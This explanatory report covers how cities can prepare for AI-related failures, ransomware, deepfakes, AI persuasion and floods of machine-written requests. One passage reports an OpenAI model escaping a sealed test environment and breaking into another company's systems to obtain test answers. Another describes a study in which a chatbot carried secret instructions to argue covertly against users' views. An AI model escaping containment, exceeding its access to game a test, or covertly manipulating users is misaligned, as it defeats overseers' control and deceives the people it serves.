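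Rehearsals for Y2K exposed problems unrelated to how computers handled dates. When Los Angeles tested its response to a power failure in June 1999, a gate at a treatment plant closed and sent millions of gallons of sewage into a park.

Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000. The Commerce Department had estimated the cost of American preparations at about $100 billion, and people still disagree about whether the preparations were necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries, schools and small firms that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. In his view, repairing most systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

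The software engineer Martyn Thomas, who had advised companies on the bug, replied in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that programmers had found and fixed many dangerous faults. Late starters also benefited from repairs others had made to shared software. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had prepared. Some errors were easy to miss. A date fault in a Sheffield hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results, and staff did not discover it for months.

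Rae Zimmerman, who studies infrastructure at New York University, credited backup networks and plans made for 2000 with helping New York's transport, phones and financial systems keep working after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much these preparations helped.

AI failures have no fixed date, and suppliers keep changing their models, so a city can't finish preparing for them. But it can begin with the same inventory of which services depend on which software. The inventory would also help in an ordinary outage, so it is worth having even if AI never causes a major one.

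### What preparation is worth

The Rockefeller Foundation's 100 Resilient Cities programme, launched in 2013, paid for member cities to appoint a chief resilience officer. It also helped them write a strategy that was broader than a hazard plan, covering both sudden shocks and long-term stresses such as unemployment. This breadth makes the programme one of the closest precedents for city-wide planning for AI.

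The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, evaluated the programme independently. Its midterm report, *Institutionalizing Urban Resilience* (Martín and McTarnaghan, 2018), found more change in how cities planned and how their departments worked together than in how cities spent money. It was too early to tell whether residents were safer. The foundation closed the programme in 2019, when many strategies were still new. A city that creates a similar post for AI would do well to pay for it from its own budget.

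The benefits of physical protection are easier to estimate. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, a 2019 study by the National Institute of Building Sciences, found that federal mitigation grants save an average of $6 for every $1 spent. Grants to reduce damage from river flooding saved about $7, and those for earthquakes and wildfires about $3 each. The researchers modelled how often disasters would happen and how much damage each project would prevent, including deaths, injuries and lost business. These estimates depend on their assumptions, including the value they placed on a life.

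Voters may give politicians little reason to invest in disaster preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded spending on relief but not on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage.

These ratios don't apply to AI, because nobody has the long record of AI outages that engineers have for floods. A city can still work out how much harm a measure would need to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose that keeping extra call-takers and interpreters available costs $100,000 a year. If a serious outage happens once every ten years, the arrangement must prevent $1 million of harm each time to pay for itself. If outages happen every two years, it needs to prevent only $200,000 of harm each time.

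### Social ties in a heat wave, an earthquake and a tsunami

In July 1995, a heat wave caused about 740 more deaths than usual in Chicago. *Heat Wave* (2002), by the sociologist Eric Klinenberg, compared two neighbouring areas with similar numbers of poor older people living alone. North Lawndale had 19 heat deaths, or 40 per 100,000 residents, while South Lawndale had three, or four per 100,000. Klinenberg found that South Lawndale's busy streets and shops gave older people somewhere to go and made them feel safe going out. In North Lawndale, which had lost many of its businesses and residents, older people were more likely to stay inside.

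Another sociologist, Mitchell Duneier, objected in 2006 that a neighbourhood's death rate can't show whether the people who died were isolated. Klinenberg rejected the criticism, but individual records offer a better test. *Heat-Related Deaths during the July 1995 Heat Wave in Chicago* (Semenza et al., 1996) compared 339 people who had died with survivors of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. People who lived alone had roughly twice the odds of dying, and those with friends nearby had lower odds. Illness could explain part of the difference, since sick people are more likely to die and also find it harder to keep up friendships. Air conditioning and transport were strongly protective too.

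In *The Power of People* (2011), the political scientist Daniel Aldrich compared how quickly the population returned to Kobe's nine wards after the 1995 earthquake, taking account of damage, density and economic conditions. Wards where residents had created more non-profit organisations recovered faster, and this predicted recovery better than any other factor he tested. But nine wards are a small sample, and people may form more organisations in places that are already recovering.

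Aldrich and Sawada (2015) examined deaths from the 2011 tsunami in 133 municipalities in Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan. Death rates ranged from zero to 10% of residents and were lower in places with stronger social ties, even after accounting for the height of the waves. They used low crime rates as an indirect measure of trust, since low crime can have many other causes.

A survey in the coastal city of Iwanuma provides stronger evidence, though on mental health. Researchers had questioned older residents seven months before the tsunami, so the disaster could not have influenced their answers. Hikichi and colleagues (2016) found that survivors who had lived in more cohesive communities were less likely to have symptoms of post-traumatic stress two and a half years later. In a 2017 study of the same city, they found that residents who moved into temporary housing as a group socialised more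 afterwards, while those who moved individually socialised less.

Strong ties can also harm outsiders. In *Building Resilience* (2012), Aldrich describes Indian villages where well-connected residents received tsunami aid while lower-caste families and widows were left out. He also describes New Orleans neighbourhoods that organised to keep out temporary housing for people displaced by Hurricane Katrina.

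### What residents and local groups can do

Residents can prepare for an AI outage much as they would for a power cut. Waltham Forest advises them to write down important phone numbers, keep a battery-powered radio and know where the nearest community hub is. The Chicago findings are a good reason to check on neighbours who live alone. Some neighbourhoods go further. In California's Community Brigades, for example, trained residents support firefighters, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025).

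Congregations often have a hall, a kitchen and a list of members who may need help, and they can organise regular phone calls. In a randomised trial of 240 people receiving meals at home in Texas, volunteers with brief training called half of them for four weeks. Kahlon and colleagues (2021) found that average loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 on a nine-point scale among those called, and from 6.5 to 6.3 among the rest. The trial was too short to show whether the benefit lasted.

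Unions know which tasks their members could still do by hand if the software failed. They can bargain for minimum staffing and paid time to practise working without AI. Some oppose the technology altogether. In October 2026 a union in Onondaga County, New York, sued to stop the county's 911 centre from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls, according to *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (2026).

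Libraries can keep printed instructions for reaching essential services and help residents whose benefit claims are stuck in a failed online system. Mutual-aid groups, in which neighbours help each other without going through a formal charity, can deliver food or lend money within days. Research on these groups consists mostly of case studies, so their effect is uncertain. The groups can also miss people who don't know a member, so a council could help by passing on requests from its welfare staff.

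### The Community AI Resilience Framework

A psychology paper from July 2026 proposes a wider programme, the Community AI Resilience Framework. It argues that most AI strategies concentrate on access to the technology and technical training, and neglect how AI may affect families, communities and people's sense of purpose. The framework has five pillars:

1. A local economy that can absorb shocks, and rules that can adapt to them
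2. Places and groups that bring people together
3. Support for people whose sense of who they are depended on their work
4. Stronger civic life and education
5. Care for shared natural and recreational spaces

Communities could begin this work without waiting for national policy. But the framework is an untested proposal, and some parts have stronger evidence than others. Disaster research supports investing in places where people meet. There is less evidence that communities can help people flourish without paid work. The OpenResearch payments brought no lasting gain in mental health, while Marienthal's guaranteed jobs gave people recognition as well as income.

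### From sudden disasters to lasting job losses

Hazard planners assume that everyone will know when an emergency has begun. The City of Lake Worth Beach, Florida, activated its continuity plan within 15 minutes when computers and phones failed at a municipal site in January 2026. A gradual fall in office hiring has no clear start, so a city would need to agree on a trigger in advance. For example, it could open an advice centre if unemployment claims from office workers stay 20% above the previous year's level for three months. London's planned Early Action System could supply the figures for such a rule.

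Gradual dependence on AI is just as hard to notice. Experts consulted by Elon University saw people slowly losing control and relying too heavily on AI as a bigger risk than a sudden disaster, according to Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026). Regular practice without the software would help call centre staff keep their skills, but it would not help a town that is losing its employers.

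Neighbours can share food and spare rooms for a few weeks after a flood, while insurance and national aid pay for rebuilding, which creates work. After lasting job losses, neighbours may be short of money themselves, and there is no rebuilding to create work. Long unemployment can also weaken community ties. In Marienthal in the early 1930s, Jahoda and her colleagues found that clubs lost members and library loans fell by about half in two years, although borrowing had become free and people had more time to read.

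The ties that protect people in a heat wave may not help them find work. Chetty and colleagues (2022), in *Social Capital I*, analysed 21 billion Facebook friendships in the United States. Children from poor families earned more as adults if they grew up where poorer people had more well-off friends. Close-knit friendship groups and high rates of volunteering did not strongly predict their earnings. A clerk who loses their job may therefore benefit more from meeting people in other occupations than from spending more time with former colleagues, though the study looked at children's prospects and not at displaced workers.

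## Attacks and outages that stopped city services

Mass job loss from AI is still mostly a forecast, but some cities have already gone weeks without their computers. In most of these cases, criminals used ransomware, which is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In others, a supplier's failure interrupted its customers' services.

### Saint Paul's network shutdown

On 25 July 2025 criminals attacked the computer network of Saint Paul, the capital of Minnesota, and the city shut the network down to isolate them. Residents lost online payments and library Wi-Fi, though 911 kept working. MPR News' *St. Paul continues to grapple with ransomware attack* (2025) reported that the city had been offline for more than two weeks and was about to reset the passwords of all 3,500 employees, which it expected to take up to three days.

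The cyberattack on St. Paul was more than the city's staff and commercial contractors could handle, so the city asked the Minnesota National Guard for help, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware gang takes credit for St. Paul cyber attack*. The city council extended the state of emergency by 90 days (Saint Paul City Council, 2025). Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025) reported that almost three months after the attack, the city had restored 75% of its systems and had paid its workers on time throughout.

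The gang, Interlock, posted 43 gigabytes of stolen files after the city refused to pay. The files came from a parks department drive and included personal details of 12,484 people, according to teiss, a security news site. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cyberattackers Leak Parks and Rec Data* notes that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published a warning about Interlock three days before the attack. That left the city very little time to act. Officials have declined to explain how the attackers got in, so it is unclear whether acting on the warning would have helped.

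Saint Paul's immediate response cost $2.5 million, Hoodline (2026) reported, or about $8 per resident, and stronger defences will cost more. Atlanta spent at least $2.6 million recovering from a 2018 attack in which the ransom demand was about $50,000, according to Built In's *Lessons From a Major Cyber Attack on a City Government*. Baltimore refused to pay a ransom of about $76,000 in 2019 and put its losses at $18.2 million. Some $8 million of that was lost or delayed revenue, and home sales stalled because the city could not check properties for unpaid bills. Paying a ransom saves less than these figures suggest, because a city that pays still has to rebuild its systems and can't make criminals delete what they stole.

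### The CodeRED alert system

Many American cities and counties used a service called CodeRED to send emergency warnings to residents' phones. A ransomware gang says it broke into the supplier, OnSolve, on 1 November 2025 and locked its files on 10 November after ransom talks failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*. By attacking the supplier, the attackers could disable a city's alerts without entering the city's own network. The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2025), in *Cyberattack disables Onsolve Code Red emergency alert system across St. Louis region*, relayed a local report that towns around St. Louis could not use the system to send tornado warnings.

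The federal government's separate alert network, which reaches phones, radio and television, should have been the backup. But many places also used CodeRED to send messages through that network, so federal officials disconnected those places as a precaution. Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) told residents of northern Minnesota that the county had lost both routes and would post warnings on its website and Facebook pages. People who were asleep or not looking for news would miss those posts.

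The company replaced the old system instead of repairing it. It loaded the new one with a backup from 31 March, more than seven months old, so some accounts were missing. People who had registered over the summer might have believed they would still get warnings. No total cost or count of undelivered warnings appears to have been published.

### The CrowdStrike update

The largest of these failures was an accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update required 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

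Emergency call centres in several states, including Alaska and Arizona, had problems, and the mayor of Portland, Oregon, declared an emergency. In England, many family doctors lost access to their appointment and records system and went back to paper. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of affected computers were working again ten days later.

Recovery was slow because technicians had to visit the many machines that crashed before they could download a correction. If a city had 5,000 such computers and each took 15 minutes to fix, the repairs would take 1,250 hours, or nearly eight working days for a team of 20. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, but there is no comparable estimate for local governments.

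### Attacks and AI failures in 2026

Suisun City, California (population about 29,000), lost more than Saint Paul did. Early on 7 August 2026, malware disrupted its 911 routing, police and fire dispatch and records, according to SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident* (2026). The city shut down its network and moved its dispatchers to the county's emergency centre. Focal News' *Bay Area Cities Hit by Ransomware as Hackers Target Public Agencies* (2026) reported that City Hall fully reopened in September, but that the dispatchers were still at the county's centre in late November and the city hoped to be fully operational by early 2027.

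Suisun City was attacked weeks after it approved a contract for stronger defences and days before they were due to start. The city manager, Bret Prebula, suspects that the attackers used AI to find the contract in published council papers, but he offered no evidence and the city could not confirm it.

Other small governments kept their emergency services running. Lancaster, Ohio, took its computers offline on 6 August and had not fully recovered three weeks later, but the attack did not directly affect 911, water or phones (Topping, 2026, *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline*). Everett, Massachusetts, closed its City Hall in September and moved essential staff to another building, but residents could still pay bills online (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Everett, Massachusetts, closes City Hall after cybersecurity incident*).

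An AI agent can also attack an organisation that no criminal has targeted. Strong Cities Network's *Understanding AI-Driven Threats to Local Governments and Social Cohesion* (2026) records a case that Siddharth Hiregowdara of CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI risks, described to officials from 21 cities. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model escaped a sealed test environment and broke into another company's systems to find the answers to its test. OpenAI's engineers noticed only when the results looked too good. An agent could break into a poorly defended city server in the same way if doing so helped it complete a task.

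There does not appear to be a public account of a city losing an essential service because an AI model stopped working. But ChatGPT had a long partial outage in June 2025, which OpenAI blamed on a routine update that cut many of its servers off from the network. Few cities depended on such a service for urgent work then, but more do now that 911 centres are adopting AI.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

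Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap AI models, which made them faster and more persistent. But they exploited old weaknesses, and the agency said ordinary good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

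A week later CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) confirmed that American state and local governments were among the victims. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not say how many or name the places. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It did not identify any victims either, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

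*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that firms helping victims recover saw 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. This is the closest thing to a measurement, but it covers only victims who hired those firms, and some of the extra breaches may not have involved AI.

The British claim about good practice is plausible. Researchers at Microsoft found in 2023 that requiring a second proof of identity at login cut the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. CISA recommends the same step, along with prompt security updates, fewer systems exposed to the internet, and separate networks so that an intruder in one department can't reach the rest.

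This is only partly reassuring, because the NCSC can't describe attacks that nobody noticed. It also says that today's automated tools are easy to detect but later ones may not be. Good practice is becoming harder to keep up, too. On 1 December the NCSC described a "significant step up" in what AI can do, after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The agency now wants organisations to install urgent updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Canadian officials have handled attacks that took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. A town whose only technician is off at weekends could not respond in time to a weekend attack.

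### Why small governments are easy targets

In a national survey published by Norris and colleagues in 2019, more than a quarter of American local governments did not know how often their networks were attacked. Until recently, some small towns were unprofitable to attack. To use invented numbers, if an attack takes $20,000 of skilled labour and one town in ten pays a $50,000 ransom, the criminals lose $15,000 per attack on average. If AI cuts the labour cost to $2,000, they make $3,000. *AI in Local Government*, by CivAI and the National League of Cities, makes the same argument that cheaper attacks make more organisations profitable to target.

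Old systems add to the risk. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). For example, criminals attacked the London borough of Hackney in 2020 and locked 440,000 files, and some services did not return to normal until 2022. The data regulator later found that the council had left a known flaw unrepaired and an unused account open with an insecure password.

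Small governments often share suppliers because they can't afford their own specialists. This usually gives them better technology than they could run alone, but one failure then affects many places. In October 2023, ransomware at Südwestfalen-IT, a public company in western Germany, disabled systems in more than 70 municipalities, some for months. A 2025 attack on the software firm Miljödata affected about 200 of Sweden's 290 municipalities.

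### Shared defence and the loss of federal money

American local governments also share their defences, mainly through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it for more than 18,000 public bodies. MS-ISAC passes on warnings, blocks known harmful websites and helps members respond to attacks. Federal funding used to make most of these services free.

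In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million from MS-ISAC's funding of roughly $27 million a year, and let the funding agreement end on 30 September. MS-ISAC now charges for membership. CISA said it would help local governments directly with grants, free tools and advice. But federal cybersecurity grants for states and localities had also shrunk, from about $375 million in 2023 to $92 million in 2025, and the 2025 rules barred recipients from spending the money on MS-ISAC services.

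Towns with the smallest budgets are the most likely to drop out, and they also have the fewest security staff. Their departure would hurt the remaining members too, because an attack on one town is often the first warning for the next. Nobody appears to have measured whether the change has led to more successful attacks.

State and national governments can fill part of the gap. In August 2019 ransomware hit more than 20 Texas local governments on the same morning, many of them through a shared contractor. Texas already had a response plan, and state teams had visited every site within a week. In Britain, the NCSC offers councils a free service that alerts them to suspicious activity on their networks.

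### Backups and tested restoration

A backup protects a city from ransomware only if the attackers can't reach it, so at least one copy should be disconnected from the network. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, a security company, 99% of state and local bodies hit by ransomware said the attackers had also gone after their backups, and about half of those attempts succeeded. Across all industries, recovery typically cost victims $3 million if they lost their backups and $375,000 if they kept them. The true benefit of safe backups is probably smaller than that difference, because Sophos sells protection against such attacks and organisations with safe backups were probably better prepared in other ways too.

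Saint Paul was able to refuse the ransom and rebuild from its backups, according to Rankiteo, a company that rates organisations' security. Baltimore's auditor found that the city's technology department had permanently lost performance records because staff had kept them only on their own computers.

Restoring a city's systems can take months even with good backups, and a city can only find out how long by testing. Once a year, it could rebuild its payroll system on spare equipment, time the work and check the age of the recovered data. Such a test would have revealed the seven-month gap in CodeRED's backups. The city should also decide which systems to restore first and who may disconnect the network. Attacks can begin outside office hours, as Suisun City's did at 5:45 in the morning. CISA recommends naming people in advance who can disconnect systems without further approval. No study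 seems to have compared cities that run these tests with similar ones that don't.

### Paper, radio and help from neighbours

Switching to paper keeps a service running, but at a lower standard. Cleveland Municipal Court in Ohio closed for a week after a ransomware attack in early 2025. It took more than three weeks to return to normal and had to reschedule dozens of trials.

The best evidence on the harm from working this way comes from hospitals, which have long had paper procedures for computer failures. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave and colleagues, 2023) compared American hospitals hit by ransomware with others that were not. Among older patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to four in 100. Paper forms were much better than nothing, but they did not replace lost test results and monitoring. Dispatchers using cards and a wall map could face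 similar problems, so a city needs extra people on shift as well as paper forms.

After the CodeRED attack, a security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine recommended backing up the main public warning system with federal phone alerts, local radio, weather radio, sirens and prepared social media posts, and running drills for its failure. Beltrami County's experience suggests also checking that each fallback works without the main supplier. There is little evidence on how many residents each method reaches when phone alerts fail.

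Suisun City's 911 service kept running because Solano County had a working dispatch centre with room for the city's dispatchers. Such help is easier to arrange beforehand, with shared radio channels, working logins and a written agreement on who pays. Texas's response in 2019 shows that a state can help many towns at once, but this evidence comes from single cases, not comparisons.

Mutual aid is also limited if every city needs help in the same week. Reuters reported at the end of November 2026 that overwhelmed response firms were turning away victims. A city that already has a contract with one should be in a stronger position than a city looking for help during an attack. Hiregowdara said at the July briefing that insurance can make sense for cities that can afford it, though a payout would not restore a dispatch system any faster.

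### Contract terms for continuity and exit

The failures of 2024 and 2025 suggest several other contract terms besides the right to export data. The time limits in the table are examples that a city would need to adapt to each service.

| What went wrong | Term that could have helped |
|---|---|
| Three days after losing CodeRED, Fort Worth still had limited information about the breach | The supplier reports a breach within 24 hours and gives daily updates |
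| OnSolve restored CodeRED from a backup more than seven months old | The supplier makes daily backups and proves once a year that it can restore them |
| Some agencies had to try to cancel their CodeRED contracts | The city may leave without a penalty after a set number of days without service |
| CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once | The city may delay updates, or test them on a few machines first |
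| An AI supplier changes or withdraws a model (a future risk) | The supplier gives 90 days' notice and keeps the old version running meanwhile |

Delaying updates can leave systems exposed, because urgent security fixes may need to go out within hours. After the 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began releasing this type of update in stages and gave customers more control over the timing.

No published evaluation shows that such clauses shorten outages. A small town may not be able to negotiate them alone, but buying jointly with other towns would give it more influence. A penalty is worth little if the contract limits damages to the fees paid, as CrowdStrike's standard terms did. In the European Union, the Data Act already gives customers of cloud services a right to switch suppliers, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. Even a good exit clause can take weeks to use, so a town would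 still need a fallback for the first day.

### Staff who can work without AI

Even if a city keeps the staff it would need in an outage, they may lose the skill to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Other things may have changed between the two periods, but a drop of that size within months is a reason for caution.

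There are no equivalent studies of call-takers or benefits staff, but aviation has longer experience of automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with the automatic systems switched off. The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well, even though many rarely practised flying by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising when an instrument had failed. A dispatch centre that practises without AI should therefore give its staff difficult calls to prioritise, and include some in which the system is still running but has the wrong address.

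## AI-generated messages, fake voices and local public debate

AI can also harm a city without disabling its computers. Someone can deceive residents with a cloned voice or a fake photograph. A campaign or company can use a chatbot to change residents' minds, sometimes with true arguments. Machine-written comments, complaints and records requests can take more time than clerks have, or make a small group look like a large one. These problems need different responses, since a phone line where voters can check a suspicious call doesn't help a clerk answer 600 lawful records requests.

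### Fake voices and pictures

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message falsely suggested that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls, and a magician said Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording.

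The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million eight months later. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relied on a law against faking caller ID, so Kramer could have received the same fine if he had used a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). His lawyers had argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it.

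The League of Women Voters also sued. It won a default judgment against Kramer, who never appeared in court, and settled with two companies involved in the calls. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) lists the laws behind the case, including the Voting Rights Act and New Hampshire's election laws. These penalties may deter phone companies from carrying such calls, but they came far too late to help anyone who had stayed home, and the number of voters who did is unknown.

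Local officials are easy to imitate because few residents know their voices well. In January 2024 a fake recording of a high school principal near Baltimore making racist remarks spread online, and he received threats. The school's athletic director later got four months in jail for disrupting the school, not for making the recording.

A hoax can also disrupt the response to an emergency. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture on social media appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge and found it undamaged. BBC News reported that the picture was probably AI-generated and that the hoax delayed 32 trains. Stopping the trains was sensible because there had been a real earthquake, but a camera on the bridge could have shown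 sooner that it was undamaged.

### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

AI can also change people's minds by arguing with them openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

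The 56 debaters in the study included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points |
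| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a contest of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to about 50 words and a minute and a half per reply, it made 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing when their partner made things up.

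In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Among people surveyed again five to ten months after the policy chats, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

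### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation with someone who wanted to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

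For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero.

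The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case on basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions to the site. When the chatbot did argue, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who received the covert arguments changed their views only slightly more than the group average. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

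A determined company could push harder than this, or train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions. The company would also be easier to catch, because outsiders could ask the chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers.

### What this could mean for a small local vote

Suppose a town of 20,000 registered voters votes on a new school, and 4,000 of them turn out. If 1,000 of those who vote regularly used a chatbot that covertly opposed the school, a 1-point effect would change ten votes and shift the margin by 20, because each vote moves from one side to the other. If a campaign instead got 200 voters to have a full, open conversation with its chatbot, a 21-point effect would change 42 votes and shift the margin by 84.

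The second figure is probably too high, because the experiment paid people to take part and measured their views immediately afterwards. Few residents would spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a campaign's chatbot. But in a small town a campaign needs only a few hundred to do so, and it could text them in the final week, so that the effect had little time to fade before the vote. Voters may also be easier to influence on local questions than on national ones, since many have not thought about the local ones and hear little from either side.

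Deception can change a result by reaching even fewer people. If calls using a cloned voice sent 2,000 likely supporters of the school to the wrong polling place and 3% of them gave up, the school would lose 60 votes. A clerk preparing for a low-turnout election therefore has more reason to worry about last-minute calls and texts than about hidden bias in a chatbot.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

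In June 2025 Southern California's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase down sales of gas heaters. The air district had estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, though most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. A consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns.

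Whether AI wrote the emails is disputed. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Staff at the air district contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the letters. That suggests some comments were fraudulent, but five replies are too few to show how many. Government Technology reported that the company told a trade magazine it had contacted more than half a million people. The campaign could have produced 20,000 messages without forgery if just 4% of those people responded.

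It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. The region's gas utility had encouraged mayors to oppose the rules, and Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* describes pressure from business groups and a lawsuit by allies of the gas industry. Associations of California cities and counties later told legislators, with more certainty than the evidence supports, that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" of the people contacted had not known about them.

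Ten people named as the senders of emails to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator said they had not sent them. When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

Fake public comments were a problem before AI chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received on internet rules in 2017 were fake. AI makes fake comments harder to recognise because it can word each one differently. In a field experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent AI-written and human-written letters to more than 7,000 American state legislators. The legislators' response rates to the two kinds of letter differed by less than two percentage points.

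### Records requests

A records request takes an office time to answer even when it is genuine. Chautauqua County, New York, had received more than 600 by June 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). One lawyer was spending three or four days a week on them, and the county planned to hire a paralegal for $105,982. If requests continued at that pace, the new post would cost about $175 for each extra request. The county attorney blamed ChatGPT for the increase, but this was a guess.

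City of Albuquerque's *Out-of-State Requests Consume Disproportionate Staff Time* (2026) reports that records requests in the New Mexico city rose by 59% in a year. It also reports that requests from outside the United States made up 10% of requests for police records but took nearly 20% of the staff time. Many ask for police video, which staff must check by hand to protect people's privacy. The city clerk told City Desk that the requests appeared to be AI-generated and that people wanted the footage for YouTube. At the Strong Cities Network briefing in July, library staff in Los Angeles also described a rise in requests and complaints that looked AI-generated.

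In the best measurement, David Cuillier of the University of Florida estimated that AI at least partly wrote 29% or more of the public records requests sent to the federal Department of Education in July 2026, compared with almost none before 2025. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) relays this estimate and also attributes the surge to companies that collect government records and sell them as leads to businesses. Two of these companies each send about 180,000 requests a year. A third claims to send 10,000 a day, which over a year would be more than double the record 1.7 million that federal agencies received in 2025.

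Even the clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, now gets requests from these companies at least once a month, up from about once a year. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of what these requests cost, so offices could charge commercial users more. They could also publish contracts and other often-requested records online so that nobody has to ask for them.

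AI can also help staff by finding documents and suggesting what to black out before a person checks its work, according to Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026). One of the people recommending this runs a company that sells AI to governments. How much work this saves depends on how much checking staff still have to do, because one missed name or address could put a witness in danger.

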